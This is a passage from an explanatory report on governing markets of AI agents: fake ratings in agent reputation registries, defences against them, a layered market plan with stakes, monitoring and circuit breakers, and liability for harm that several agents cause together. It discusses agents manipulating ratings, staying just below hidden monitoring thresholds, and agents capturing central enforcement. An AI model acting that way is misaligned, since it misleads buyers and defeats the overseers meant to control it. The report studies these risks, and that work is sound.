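rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two to reach 90. The median agent needed only one, which cost from about a quarter of a US cent to five and a half cents, depending on the blockchain. The registry's designers don't recommend relying on the raw average and expect others to build filters, but a system for judging the reviewers didn't yet exist. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 505,567 ratings by 1 September 2026, from only 21,872 addresses.

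Two broad approaches could make fake ratings less useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would tie every agent to a verified person or company, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner's agents could be recognised and ignored. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids identity checks by rating a provider on the payments that connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating these ratings cost about 20% of the buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similar buyers. An honest newcomer with no payment history would presumably also find it hard to get a good rating.

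Even a genuine record helps only if agents use it well. Tewolde and colleagues' models usually defected against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Giving them more detail about a partner's past made the results slightly worse. The models had to play with randomly assigned partners, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could refuse a partner and look for another.

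### A market with rules of entry

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, combine many of these tools in a plan for governing whole markets of agents. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one system. Safety tests on each agent could then miss it. Their plan has four layers: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation.

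To enter such a market, an agent would need an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. It would deposit a stake before taking a high-stakes job. Payment software would release the fee only after checking the work, and an AI judge would assess results that simple software can't. Agents would also pay for harm to others, such as a fee for filling a shared database with duplicates. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if trading became dangerously fast or one group of agents took over too many resources.

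Tomašev and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and many of the parts don't exist yet. They expect several defences to work where one fails, provided the defences don't all have the same weakness. The Cournot experiment tested enforcement in a market of only two firms, neither of which could leave. An agent that faced taxes and stakes in one market might prefer a market without them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) treats a spontaneous market with open boundaries to the human economy as the default, and it isn't clear who could set the rules of entry to such a market.

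The more basic objection is that whoever runs the market becomes a central controller. Tomašev and colleagues concede that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it and use it as a weapon. The operator could cancel an agent's identity, freeze its stake and stop its trades. This isn't central control in the strict sense, because the operator wouldn't choose each agent's actions. But if agents had nowhere else to do business, the threat of exclusion could work almost as well as a command.

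Publishing the rules limits this power, because outsiders can check whether the operator followed them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do this with their graph and a permanent log of every penalty. But Tomašev and colleagues want some monitoring thresholds to stay hidden and change over time, so that agents can't stay just below them. Secret thresholds make an operator harder to cheat, but also harder to hold to account. The operator could compromise by publishing the penalties and letting several independent auditors see the thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues propose several independent overseers, though these could be captured too.

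### Who answers for harm that no single agent caused?

Suppose one firm's agent gives out customers' addresses, and a rival's agent gives out the dates on which customers have suspended deliveries. A third agent combines the two into a list of empty houses, and burglars use the list to rob them. The first two agents may each have followed their instructions and passed every safety test.

Existing law on negligence, contracts and crime applies to AI companies. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether that law suits general-purpose AI, because harm is hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework made for autonomous agents. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk, but it doesn't assign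 responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security. Such standards could help establish whose agents were involved in an incident, but a court or legislature would still have to decide who is liable.

Four parties could each have done something to prevent the burglaries, and there is a reason not to blame any of them for everything.

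| Party | What it can do | Why it shouldn't always pay for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of an agent | Correct a fault in every copy | Can't foresee every agent that its own will meet |
| Principal | Set the agent's task and limits | Can't see other principals' instructions |
| Operator of the market | Look for patterns across many agents | Would have a reason to control everything agents do |
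| Receiver | Check or refuse what others offer | May have no alternative supplier |

The householders don't appear in the table. They made no decision about any of the agents, so advice to choose partners carefully doesn't help them.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that blame need not fall only on the user or only on the company that built the system, because courts already have ways to divide liability. Under joint and several liability, the householders could claim the full £12,000 from any one of the firms at fault, and that firm could then demand contributions from the others. If a court put the three firms' shares of the fault at 50%, 30% and 20%, they would end up paying £6,000, £3,600 and £2,400. The householders would not have to work out each firm's share, but they would still have to identify at least one party that did something wrong.

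It may be impossible to determine who is responsible for what a group of agents does. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes agents that pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, so that nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. Counting the agents can also be difficult. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses a hypothetical agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to raise the question of whether the law should treat copies acting together as one agent or many. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies promise theory and concludes that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end.

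Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law, which can hold a firm liable without finding an employee at fault. This works well if one firm runs all the agents. Agents from rival firms have no common owner or shared assets to pay from, so the victims would need another fund. A market operator could create one by requiring insurance for entry and charging riskier agents more. The higher charges would also give owners a reason to make their agents safer. If the agents met outside any such market and no court could find a party at fault, the householders would bear the loss or claim on their own insurance.
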